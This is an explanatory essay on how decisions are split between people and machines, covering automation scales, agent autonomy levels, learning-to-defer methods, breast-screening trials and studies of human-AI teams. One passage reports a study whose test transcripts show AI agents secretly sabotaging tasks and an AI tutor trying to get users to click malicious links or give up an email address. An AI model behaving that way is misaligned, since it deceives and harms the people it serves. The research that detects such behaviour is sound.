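Engineers had to decide what to automate in aircraft and control rooms long before software screened job applicants. In 1951 a group led by the American psychologist Paul Fitts, working on air traffic control, listed what people and machines each did better. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts learned long ago, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgment. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks, calculating, doing many things at once, and storing information briefly and then erasing it completely.

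The obvious rule is to give each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine, but lists of what each does better go out of date. A phone can now recognise a song in a noisy bar, and a database is more reliable than a clerk's memory. *Learning Paradigms for Hybrid Decision-Making Systems* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2026) still lists expertise, understanding of context, common sense and lateral thinking as human strengths, and computational power and the capacity to work at scale as machine strengths. The mathematical results of 2026 make expertise and lateral thinking look doubtful as human advantages, at least in mathematics.

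Even an accurate list would omit some effects of automation. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) point out in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can create new coordination work. For example, a pilot whose autopilot holds the altitude now has to watch the autopilot. This is a different task from flying, and whoever divides the work has to ask whether people are good at it.

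Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles with mechanical arms that people operated remotely. A computer could take over part of the work, so they needed to describe degrees of control between fully manual and fully automatic. Later writers usually give their ten levels in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
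|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses from the few |
| 4 | Recommends one | Chooses, knowing the recommendation |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person objects in time | Can veto |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Learns what happened |
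| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Can ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | May never find out |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Nothing |

At level 5, the person approves the machine's choice instead of making their own. If the operator doesn't respond, perhaps because they have fallen asleep, a level 5 system waits, while a level 6 system goes ahead. From level 7 on, the person learns of an action only when it is too late to prevent it, although they may still be able to undo it.

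In *Human–machine collaboration for enhanced decision-making in governance*, Van Rooy (2024) uses a simpler five-step scale from a 2021 taxonomy by Simmler and Frischknecht. The machine offers options, acts on approval, acts unless vetoed, acts and then informs, or acts alone. A satnav that proposes routes is at the first step, and a building that locks its own doors and notifies the guards is at the fourth. Van Rooy's example of acting unless vetoed is a spam filter, which seems wrong because the filter moves a message before its owner has seen it, and the owner can only move it back. That is harmless for most email, but someone who buys a system because it "has a human veto" should find out whether the veto comes before or after the action.

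The hiring software is only at level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because it narrows the options and a person chooses among them. But it rejects 80 out of 100 applicants before that person chooses. The scale ranks systems by who makes the final decision, so it understates how much the software decides earlier.

Parasuraman and colleagues largely solve this problem by dividing a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each can be automated to a different degree. In the hiring example, the software gathers and scores the applications without human help, so the first two functions are highly automated. The choice is shared, because the manager picks from the software's shortlist. If the software also emails the rejections, that action is fully automated, though the manager may still phone the successful applicant herself. A company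 that described its system this way would find it harder to claim that the software merely assists.

The model's main test for any proposed level is its effect on the people involved. Designers should ask, for instance, whether operators will still know what is going on and whether they will become complacent or lose their skill. The machine's reliability and the consequences of errors come second, because even a reliable machine can leave people unable to cope when it fails.

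A middle level of automation is not automatically a safe compromise. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with a simulated control task. While the computer worked, operators performed best when it carried out the actions for them. When it failed, those who had handed over the actions recovered less well. Results were also worse when the person and the computer drew up the options together than when either did so alone.

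Such results may not fully carry over to a real control room. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models built on how individuals process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They want researchers to rely less on artificial set-ups and to study the problems that designers of real workplaces face. On this view, levels of automation are useful for stating who does what, but a poor basis for predicting how well that division will work.

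### What the user of an AI agent still does

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, so asking who makes "the decision" is often too crude. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. It illustrates all five with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

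- **Operator:** The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report, but acts only when the user asks or agrees.
- **Collaborator:** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any of the agent's tasks.
- **Consultant:** The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can comment or pause it but may have no way to take over.
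- **Approver:** The agent picks its own sources and data. It contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something that requires approval.
- **Observer:** The agent makes every decision. The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make even a very capable agent consult the user before every action. If so, Butler and many since were wrong to assume that better machines must mean less control for people. The argument is right that developers can do this, but they may not, because every question takes the user's time, and a company whose rivals have dropped the questions will be tempted to follow.

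A named role may also mean little in practice. Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent that needs a single approval to earn money carries similar risks to one that earns it unaided. Approvers may click "yes" without reading once the requests become routine. An observer's off-switch helps only if the observer learns in time that the machine needs stopping, a limitation Wiener identified in 1960. Feng and colleagues think the risks of observer-level agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for agents sealed off from the outside world and for work so complex that a user's interventions would only add errors. The second exception will cover more work as agents improve.

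They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that developers renew the certificate whenever they give the agent new tools or a new setting. To find an agent's level, testers would first run it alone. If it scored below a pass mark, they would add approvals, then consultation, and so on until it passed. This seems to make the level depend on capability again, since a weak agent needs more help than a strong one. A buyer would also want to know what the agent does when help is available but not needed.

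*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses the levels to sort a company's own agents by risk and calls for stricter governance at higher levels. But the same number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales. On one, level 3 is a collaboration between equals, while on Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent leads and the user advises. "Consultant" refers to the AI on the first scale and to the user on the second. A contract for "a level 3 agent" could therefore mean either, so it is safer to specify what the user can see, change and stop.

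Most people would apparently choose one of the lower levels. Lubars and Tan (2019) surveyed people about 100 tasks drawn from research, popular media and everyday life. Respondents seldom wanted AI to have full control and strongly preferred that people lead and the machine help. The survey predates today's agents, and people might now answer differently about tasks they already hand over. People who prefer to lead also don't necessarily do it well, as chess players have discovered.

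### What happened to human-computer chess teams

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Wilson, Lakshmanan and colleagues, in *A Crossroads for Hybrid Human-Machine decision-making*, observe that this celebrated achievement involved no collaboration between person and machine. Kasparov responded by trying to play with a computer instead of against one. In 1998 he played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each player could consult a chess program during the game. The program handled tactics, where people blunder, so the player could concentrate on strategy.

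In 2005 an online chess tournament allowed any mixture of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were skilled at directing the programs, comparing their suggestions and deciding which positions needed more analysis. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with machines could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer. For years afterwards, people cited the result as evidence that human-machine teams would continue to outperform machines alone.

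This was good evidence for 2005, when the human members were useful because programs misjudged some long-term plans and different programs had different weaknesses. Each improvement in the programs left fewer mistakes for a person to correct. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had won 28 games and drawn the other 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program. AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and had acquired the strategic judgment that people used to contribute.

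At ordinary playing speeds, the human partner probably stopped helping during the 2010s. No single match shows exactly when, because teams differed in their computers as well as their people, and a person with days to spend on a move can remain useful for longer than one with minutes. Today a player who overrules a top program is far more likely to spoil its move than to improve it.

In a confirmation tree, people who once improved a machine's decisions can make them worse as the machine improves, even if their own judgement hasn't declined. In the earlier example, each of the two people is right 80 per cent of the time, and they overrule the machine only when both disagree with it. Both are right in 64 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 4 per cent, so when they agree, the odds are 16 to 1 that they are right. Overruling the machine therefore improves accuracy only if the machine is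 right less than about 94 per cent of the time. If the machine improves to 98 per cent, the people add errors, and the tree as a whole is right only about 95 per cent of the time.

People can also lose their advantage over machines quickly outside chess. In forecasting, the professionals' clear lead over the best programs shrank to a statistical tie in about a year. An organisation that gives people a role because of their skill should set a date for checking whether they still have the advantage. But chess is unusual because everyone agrees that the aim is to win. Where people dispute the aim, as with parole, they still have to settle it themselves.

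### Assigning decisions to agents at One New Zealand

Companies with dozens of AI agents can't debate every decision from first principles. *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), a briefing from the MIT research centre CISR, presents an "AI Decision Matrix" developed from interviews with executives at nine companies. The matrix sorts decisions by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determine the answer, and by risk, meaning how much damage a wrong answer would do and how hard it would be to reverse. The main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026.

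| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Routine: an agent selects groups of customers for a marketing campaign | Consequential: agents upgrade customers' plans and open support tickets |
| **High ambiguity** | Exploratory: agents draft campaign ideas, and staff choose among them | Strategic: an agent recommends how to manage the network's power use, and people decide |

Some high-risk decisions can be automated. The company One New Zealand automates many customer requests where a mistake would be serious, because it can state clear limits for them. Its leaders ruled that a software agent must never give a customer a wrong price, and the company used this rule to decide which requests need a person. Agents now resolve more than 60 per cent of the questions customers ask in its app. The company tries each new agent on a small group first and names a manager who is accountable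 for its results. The chief financial officer, for example, was accountable for an agent that reconciles accounts.

MIT CISR also divides each decision into framing the problem, acting on it and learning from the outcome. For routine decisions, people frame the problem in advance, and the agent then acts and learns while a manager watches for patterns. For strategic decisions, executives frame the problem and learn from the outcome, and AI supports the action. This division is useful because the levels of automation start after somebody has decided what the problem is. In the hiring example, whoever tells the software what a good applicant looks like has more influence than the manager who chooses from its shortlist.

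The briefing gives little evidence that One New Zealand divided its decisions well. It relies on an interview with the company's AI chief and material the company approved. It reports that the marketing agent cut the time needed to select customers by 60 per cent, but gives no error rates for any agent.

The matrix also measures risk by financial, operational and reputational impact, which in practice will mean impact on the company. Wrongly rejecting a good applicant does an employer almost no harm if the shortlist contains another. A manager could therefore rate the 80 rejections as low risk, although each may matter a great deal to the person rejected. A company that wants to use the matrix fairly should rate the risk twice, once for itself and once for the people the decision affects, and use the higher rating.

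Decisions can also shift gradually from one box of the matrix to another. Marketing staff at One New Zealand first used agents to draft content and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish and adapt to customers' behavior. MIT CISR notes that this moves the work from exploratory to strategic and raises new questions about accountability. The company's network agents are also gradually gaining more power to act on their own readings, even though the matrix puts network decisions under human leadership. Each extension may be sensible, since the agents have worked well so far. But a manager who approved an agent to draft advertisements has not approved it to run campaigns, so the company should require a new decision before the agent takes on the larger job.

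## Setting the rule for which cases go to a person

Any company that lets AI agents settle some customer requests needs a hand-over rule for sending the rest to people. When an AI agent settles a request, nobody checks its answer before it takes effect, so a bad rule can cancel out the benefit of having both good AI agents and good staff.

### When a person's time is worth its cost

The rule compares what each choice is likely to cost:

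*Hand case x to a person if the person's expected loss on x, plus the cost of the person's time, is less than the machine's expected loss on x.*

Expected loss is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. If all mistakes are equally bad and people's time is free, each case should go to the person or the machine, whichever is more likely to get it right.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims to decide. Its software is right on 97 per cent of the 800 easy claims and on 70 per cent of the 200 hard ones. The insurer considers handing the hard claims to an adjuster.

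| Who decides the hard claims | Easy claims right | Hard claims right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software | 776 | 140 | 916 |
| An adjuster who is right on 80 per cent of them | 776 | 160 | 936 |
| An adjuster who is right on 65 per cent of them | 776 | 130 | 906 |

The adjuster's accuracy affects the total only on the claims handed over. If the weaker adjuster in the table is right on 95 per cent of easy claims and the stronger one on only 85 per cent, then working alone on all 1,000 claims, the first would get 890 right and the second 840. The first still makes the combined result worse, although most managers would prefer her. The second improves it despite being much less accurate than the software overall.

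The cost of an adjuster's time can change which claims should go to a person. Suppose a wrong decision does €500 of harm and an adjuster's time costs €30 per claim. On a hard claim, the expected loss is €150 if the software decides and €100 if the second adjuster does. Her time brings the total to €130, so handing her the claim saves €20. On an easy claim, the software's expected loss is only €15, so even an adjuster who never made a mistake would cost more than she saved.

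The insurer also has to decide whose losses to count. Wrongly refusing a claim may save the insurer money but leave the customer unable to afford to mend the roof. If the €500 includes only the insurer's own losses, the rule will send too few refusals to a person.

The rule also can use only what the machine can observe. Meehl's formula for predicting whether a professor will go to the cinema takes no account of his broken leg, so it would not hand his case to a person. An insurer can partly make up for this by letting customers ask for a person. It can also have adjusters decide a random sample of the claims that the software would normally handle. Without that sample, the insurer would soon have no recent record of how well its adjusters do on such claims, so it could not tell whether the rule was still right.

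### Training the machine and the rule together

An older method, rejection learning, has the machine pass a case to a person whenever its own confidence is too low. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, object that this ignores how well that person would judge the case. They imagine a program that detects melanoma but often misses a form without pigment. Rejection learning would send suspected cases of this form to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising it, the patient is better off with the program's uncertain answer.

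Madras and colleagues call their alternative "learning to defer". Designers train the machine to improve the combined decisions of machine and person. The machine then hands over more cases of the kinds the person decides well, and fewer where the person is inaccurate or biased against a group of patients. The researchers found gains in accuracy and fairness, but had to simulate the human decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to obtain.

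Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, offer a way to do this that needs only a small change to an ordinary classifier, a program that chooses one of several answers:

1. Collect past cases, each with the correct answer and the answer a person gave.
2. Add "hand over" to the program's list of possible answers.
3. For each case, adjust the program to give more weight to the correct answer. If the person was also right, adjust it to give more weight to "hand over" as well.
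4. When a new case arrives, follow the option with the most weight.

After ideal training, each answer's weight is proportional to the chance that it is correct, and the weight of "hand over" is proportional to the chance that the person is right. Suppose a claim has a 70 per cent chance of being valid, and the adjuster is right on 80 per cent of such claims. The weights for "valid", "invalid" and "hand over" are in the ratio 70 to 30 to 80, so the claim goes to the adjuster. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the method makes the same decisions as the hand-over rule when the person's time is ignored, and designers can add a penalty for using it.

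Training the program together with the hand-over rule can work better than making the program as accurate as possible on its own and then comparing it with a separate estimate of the person's reliability. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example in which the cases form two groups and the program can only separate "yes" from "no" with a single straight line. The person makes no mistakes on the larger group. A program trained alone tries to fit both groups with one line and fits neither well. Training it with the rule lets it leave the larger group to the person and fit the smaller one well. The gain should be largest when the program is simple or the data are scarce. A powerful model can often handle both groups, so training it separately probably loses less accuracy.

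A rule that fits one group of people may not fit their successors. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, say that conventional systems adapt poorly to new experts, and that existing remedies need many labelled human decisions. Their method estimates an expert's strengths from a small sample of past decisions, as few as 20 in the most extreme test. It worked well on ten simulated experts, who in two of the three tests were always right about eight kinds of image and always wrong about the other two. Real adjusters are less consistent, and they improve with practice.

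### What a confidence score has to do

A company that buys a finished model usually can't retrain it to suit its staff. It can still set a confidence threshold, so that the machine decides the cases above it and people decide the rest. This works only if the confidence scores are informative.

One requirement is calibration, which means that the software's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the insurer's software reports 95 per cent confidence on the hard claims but is right on only 70 per cent of them. If the rule sends a claim to the adjuster only when confidence is below 90 per cent, the software will keep all the hard claims, even though the adjuster is better at them.

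But a well-calibrated score can still be useless for deciding which claims to send to a person. If the software reported 91.6 per cent confidence on every claim, it would be perfectly calibrated, since it gets 916 of the 1,000 right, yet the insurer could not use the score to find the hard claims. If the insurer sent the better adjuster 200 claims at random, she would get about 168 right, compared with 183 for the software, and the total would fall to about 901. A threshold works only if scores are higher when the machine is right than when it is wrong, which researchers call discrimination.

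### Why routing gained little on mixed questions

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested hand-over rules on a much wider range of tasks than most earlier studies. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering graduate-level science, reading comprehension, fact-finding and puzzles. Some questions asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They also recruited over 420 people online and collected three to five human answers to each question.

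The researchers dropped one source of questions because the AI got 98.3 per cent of them right, which left almost nothing for people to improve. They used 40 per cent of the remaining 1,586 questions to set the thresholds and tested the rules on the other 952. The AI alone was right on 68.9 per cent of these, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9 per cent. The best routing rule reached 69.3 per cent, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone, which is too small a gain to distinguish from chance in this study.

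A better rule could have produced a larger gain, though not a huge one. The AI was wrong and the people were right on 8.9 per cent of questions, so a perfect rule would have reached about 78 per cent accuracy. The actual rules sent hardly any of these questions to a person. In the transcripts about deception, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, so recalibration can't fix the problem. In one set of these transcripts, where agents secretly sabotaged routine tasks, the AI was confidently wrong about 40 per cent of the time.

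On the other questions, low confidence was a better sign that the AI might be wrong, but people found many of the same questions hard. On the 122 test questions where the AI was least confident compared with others from the same source, it was right 37.7 per cent of the time and the people's majority answer was right 35.2 per cent of the time. The hand-over rule needs estimates of how well both the person and the machine will do, and a threshold on the machine's confidence gives only the estimate for the machine.

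Xu and colleagues also tried helping people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. When participants saw the AI's two most likely answers with explanations, their average accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. Most of the improvement came from accepting correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, participants adopted its suggestion 61 per cent of the time and did not do significantly better than people without help.

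In another version, the AI split each question into smaller tasks and handed off the ones it was unsure of. This helped with questions that required looking up several facts, but failed on every transcript about deception. In one, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI split the question into ten tasks about weeds, ground cover and cats, none of which was to check whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Across the full test set, neither kind of help beat simple routing.

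The type of case may be a better guide than confidence. In one set of transcripts, people caught social manipulation that the AI missed, such as a tutor steering the conversation to obtain a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats that people missed, such as suspicious links. A rule could send each type to whichever handles it better. This pattern comes from a small number of disagreements examined afterwards, so it would need to be tested on new transcripts.

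### Why routing worked for fact-checking

An earlier experiment, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), had gone better. People and an AI system checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model. The AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed. Sentences went to people if that share was 62 per cent or less, as it was for 280 of them. The table compares the two studies, with people's answers decided by majority.

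| Correct answers | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all cases | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People alone, all cases | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI on its least confident cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People on those same cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Best routing without help for people | 89.3% | 69.3% |

Routing helped in the fact-checking study because people did better than the AI on the sentences it was least sure of, even though they did worse overall. The insurer's second adjuster is in the same position. Xu and colleagues' participants had no such advantage, and many of the questions required specialist knowledge they lacked. Experts might have done better, and a newer model might leave people less to correct.

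The fact-checking result may slightly overstate the gain, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain. Xu and colleagues chose theirs using separate questions. Still, a range of thresholds improved on the AI alone in fact-checking, so the gain there does not depend on one particular threshold.

Jain and colleagues raised overall accuracy further, to 91.3 per cent, by showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its verdict. When they repeated the experiment with more practised participants, routing alone reached 90.3 per cent, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made these participants less accurate.

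An organisation therefore has to retest its rule as its staff gain experience, as well as when the machine improves.

### One radiologist or two

A hand-over rule can also save skilled people's time. The best evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to one in which AI determined how many radiologists would read the scan.

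The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a later comparison of versions of the same software, reports that one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. At least one radiologist read every scan, so this was a cautious form of delegation in which the AI's score determined only whether there was a second reading.

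*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the latest results, which cover interval cancers, the ones doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists for every scan |
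|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalls for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught by screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings, and screening found more cancers without a significant increase in false alarms. The trial's main aim was to show that the AI procedure did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than a fifth, and it did. The lower rate in the table could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* therefore overstates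 the evidence on interval cancers.

The trial tested the hand-over rule and the highlighting together, so it can't show exactly what each contributed. Removing a second reader would not by itself increase detections, so the extra detections probably came from the highlighting and the time saved from the rule. A hospital that copied the rule but not the highlighting might save as much time but miss more cancers.

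Finding more cancers can also have a downside, because some cancers that have not yet spread into surrounding tissue would never have caused harm. The AI group had 68 cancers at this stage, compared with 45 in the other group. About half of the increase was in the high-grade type, which is more dangerous. The trial's senior author, Lång, told The ASCO Post that further screening rounds and cost-effectiveness studies would be needed to understand the long-term benefits and risks.

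A hospital also has to recheck the threshold when the supplier updates the software. In the comparison of versions on past scans, the version used in the trial gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of screen-detected cancers, and a newer version gave it to 93.5 per cent. Even if the threshold stayed at 10, an update would therefore change which women got a second reader. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers.

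### Letting the person or the machine decide when to hand over

In the Swedish trial, the threshold was fixed in advance. A person using an AI assistant often decides task by task whether to delegate, and may be unable to tell which tasks the assistant will do well. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a flight-booking agent that travellers never use for business trips, because it doesn't know their employers' rules and their schedules well enough. Its designer would do better to concentrate on personal trips, even if that made the agent worse at booking business ones.

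Greenwood and colleagues prove that the machine that is most accurate on its own can work far less well with people than one designed for the tasks they will delegate. Finding the best design can be very hard, because each change to the machine may also change which tasks people hand over. In their simulations, repeatedly adjusting the machine to its current use often gave good results but sometimes missed the best design. A company that sells an agent should therefore measure its accuracy on the tasks customers give it, as well as on a general benchmark.

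AI agents can also decide for themselves when to involve a person. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a small maze in which a model and a person each controlled a figure. They won together as soon as either figure reached the exit, and the goal was to get there in as few turns as possible. On each turn, the model could move its own figure or give the person the turn, with or without recommending a direction. The person could ignore the recommendation.

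Four of the researchers played 120 games each with four models. Three of the models could solve almost any of the mazes alone. When the person's figure was closer to the exit, these three gave the person the first turn in 78 to 83 per cent of games. When the two figures were equally close or the model's was closer, these models nearly always took the first turn themselves. The fourth model, Command R, solved only 22 per cent of mazes alone. It gave the person the first turn more often when the figures were equally close than when the person's was closer.

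This is a good reason not to judge an agent by how often it consults people. An agent may seldom ask because it divides the work sensibly, or often ask because it cannot do the job or recognise when help is useful.

No model's first move in the 480 games gave the person a turn without also recommending a direction. That was reasonable because the model could see the whole maze, while the person could see only the area around their own figure. The person's advantage was their figure's better position, so the models had little to gain from the person's judgment. The study used one kind of maze and four players, all of them its authors, so it provides little evidence about how agents behave when the person knows more.

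A hand-over rule can easily leave out when the person should see the agent's recommendation. If an agent passes a disputed insurance claim to an adjuster and recommends refusing it, the adjuster may simply approve the refusal without assessing the claim, although the company's records will show that a person decided. A company that wants the adjuster's own judgment should have the agent hand over the claim and the evidence, but hold back its recommendation until the adjuster has recorded a decision.

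## Testing whether person and machine together beat the better of the two

If an insurer's adjuster decides before seeing the agent's recommendation, the insurer also has a record of the adjuster's answer, the agent's answer and the company's final decision for each disputed claim. Once it learns which claims were valid, it can check whether the two together did better than either alone.

### Three scores on the same cases

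The test compares how often the person is right alone, how often the machine is right alone, and how often the two are right when working together. All three scores must come from the same cases or from random samples of the same pool. If the machine works alone only on easy claims and the adjuster sees only hard ones, the machine will look better than it is.

A person and a machine achieve augmentation if together they beat the person alone, and complementarity if they also beat the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes two experiments that show the difference. The experiments differed only in their task; both drew participants from the same pool, used the same interface and gave people advice from an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time.

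| Correct answers | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

With the birds, people and AI together did better than either alone. With the hotel reviews, the AI's advice raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI would have done better still on its own. Researchers who had measured only that gain would have reported a success.

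When the machine is better than the person, the person can do better than they would alone just by accepting all its recommendations. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why that person should be involved at all, unless law or ethics requires it. Where a person is required, augmentation is the right test. A hospital that is not allowed to let software diagnose patients on its own needs to know only whether its doctors do better with the software than without it.

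The Swedish breast-screening trial tested augmentation. No group of women had their scans read by AI alone, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists added to the AI.

The test also needs an agreed right answer, so it can't settle how much weight a parole board should give to mercy.

### What 420 papers found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on people working with generative AI. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, following a protocol the researchers had registered in advance. The agents narrowed 15,495 records to 420 papers, which yielded 1,955 comparisons between people with AI and people without it.

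These experiments measured things as different as accuracy, speed and creative quality. To put them on one scale, the researchers used a statistic called Hedges' g:

*g = (average result of the team − average result of the baseline) ÷ standard deviation × small-sample correction*

The standard deviation measures how widely individual results vary. The correction reduces g by about 4 per cent when an experiment compares two groups of ten people, and by almost nothing in a large study. If unaided people average 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means that people with AI average 65.

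People with AI did better on average than people alone, with a g of 0.53. If results follow a bell curve, the average result with AI would beat about 70 per cent of the results without it. Only 171 comparisons also measured the AI alone. In those, the team did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.35. The team's average result would therefore fall below about 64 per cent of the better party's results.

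The 2024 analysis had found much the same in 106 earlier experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. Person and machine together had a g of 0.64 relative to people alone and −0.23 relative to the better party. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the shortfall is unlikely to be specific to one generation of systems. The difference between −0.23 and −0.35 doesn't show that the shortfall is growing, because the margins of error overlap widely.

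This average is a poor guide to any particular arrangement, because about 94 per cent of the variation in the comparisons with the better party reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. In the 2024 analysis, teams did better than either party when people alone outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI when the AI alone outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine.

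The newer analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the task. This modestly supports dividing decisions between them over having both judge everything. Divided work did better than undivided work, but that doesn't show that it beat the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features of the studies one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

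The negative result comes from only 54 experiments. When the researchers removed eight with unusual results, g shrank to −0.20 but stayed negative. They included only peer-reviewed papers in English. Because peer review is slow, many of the AI systems will have been older than those now on sale. The gain over people alone may be somewhat overstated, because small experiments reported larger gains than big ones, as can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. The agents may also have made mistakes. A second AI checked samples of 30 papers and found no wrong figures, but it agreed with only 83 per cent of the decisions about which papers to include.

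The method also works against teams because it uses the higher solo score in each experiment as the baseline, and that score probably benefited from some luck. The effect is largest when person and machine are about equally good, which is also when a team has the best chance of beating both.

### Counting overrides

To judge its own arrangement, an organisation can use an accounting rule from Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. Suppose a person makes the final decision and departs from the machine's answer only when their own answer was different. Wherever the person does not override the machine, the team gives the machine's answer, so the two score the same. An override is right if the machine was wrong and the person was right, and it gains the team one correct answer. A wrong override loses one. So:

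*team's correct answers − machine's correct answers = right overrides − wrong overrides*

The team beats the machine alone exactly when the person overrides the machine correctly more often than incorrectly. Similarly, it beats the person alone when the person gives way to the machine correctly more often than incorrectly.

People sometimes also reject an answer that both had given. For example, a doctor sees no fracture, the program reports none either, and on a second look the doctor decides that there is one. To cover such cases, the right-hand side needs another term:

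*+ shared answers rightly rejected − shared answers wrongly rejected*

Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven clinical studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one, clinicians watched 30 short colonoscopy videos and judged the risk of bleeding, with help from a simulated AI. In another, 21 endoscopists diagnosed bowel growths from 504 video clips, with help from a real AI tool.

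| | Bleeding risk, simulated AI | Bowel growths, real AI |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 5,149 | 10,580 |
| Right overrides | 410 | 954 |
| Wrong overrides | 649 | 251 |
| Shared answers rightly rejected | 4 | 245 |
| Shared answers wrongly rejected | 53 | 173 |
| Team's correct answers minus the AI's | −288 | +775 |
| Doctors alone | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| AI alone | 83.5% | 72.9% |
| Together | 77.9% | 80.2% |

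In the bleeding study, the team lost 239 correct answers through overrides and another 49 by rejecting shared answers. The doctors still did five points better than they had alone, so a hospital that tested only for augmentation would have counted the result as a success. In the study of bowel growths, the team did better than either the doctors or the AI alone.

In four of the seven studies, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and the team did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, the doctors were more accurate, and the team beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call the failure in the first four studies a "dominance trap". They argue that a machine's large advantage can discourage people from correcting it, so the team misses errors that people could have caught.

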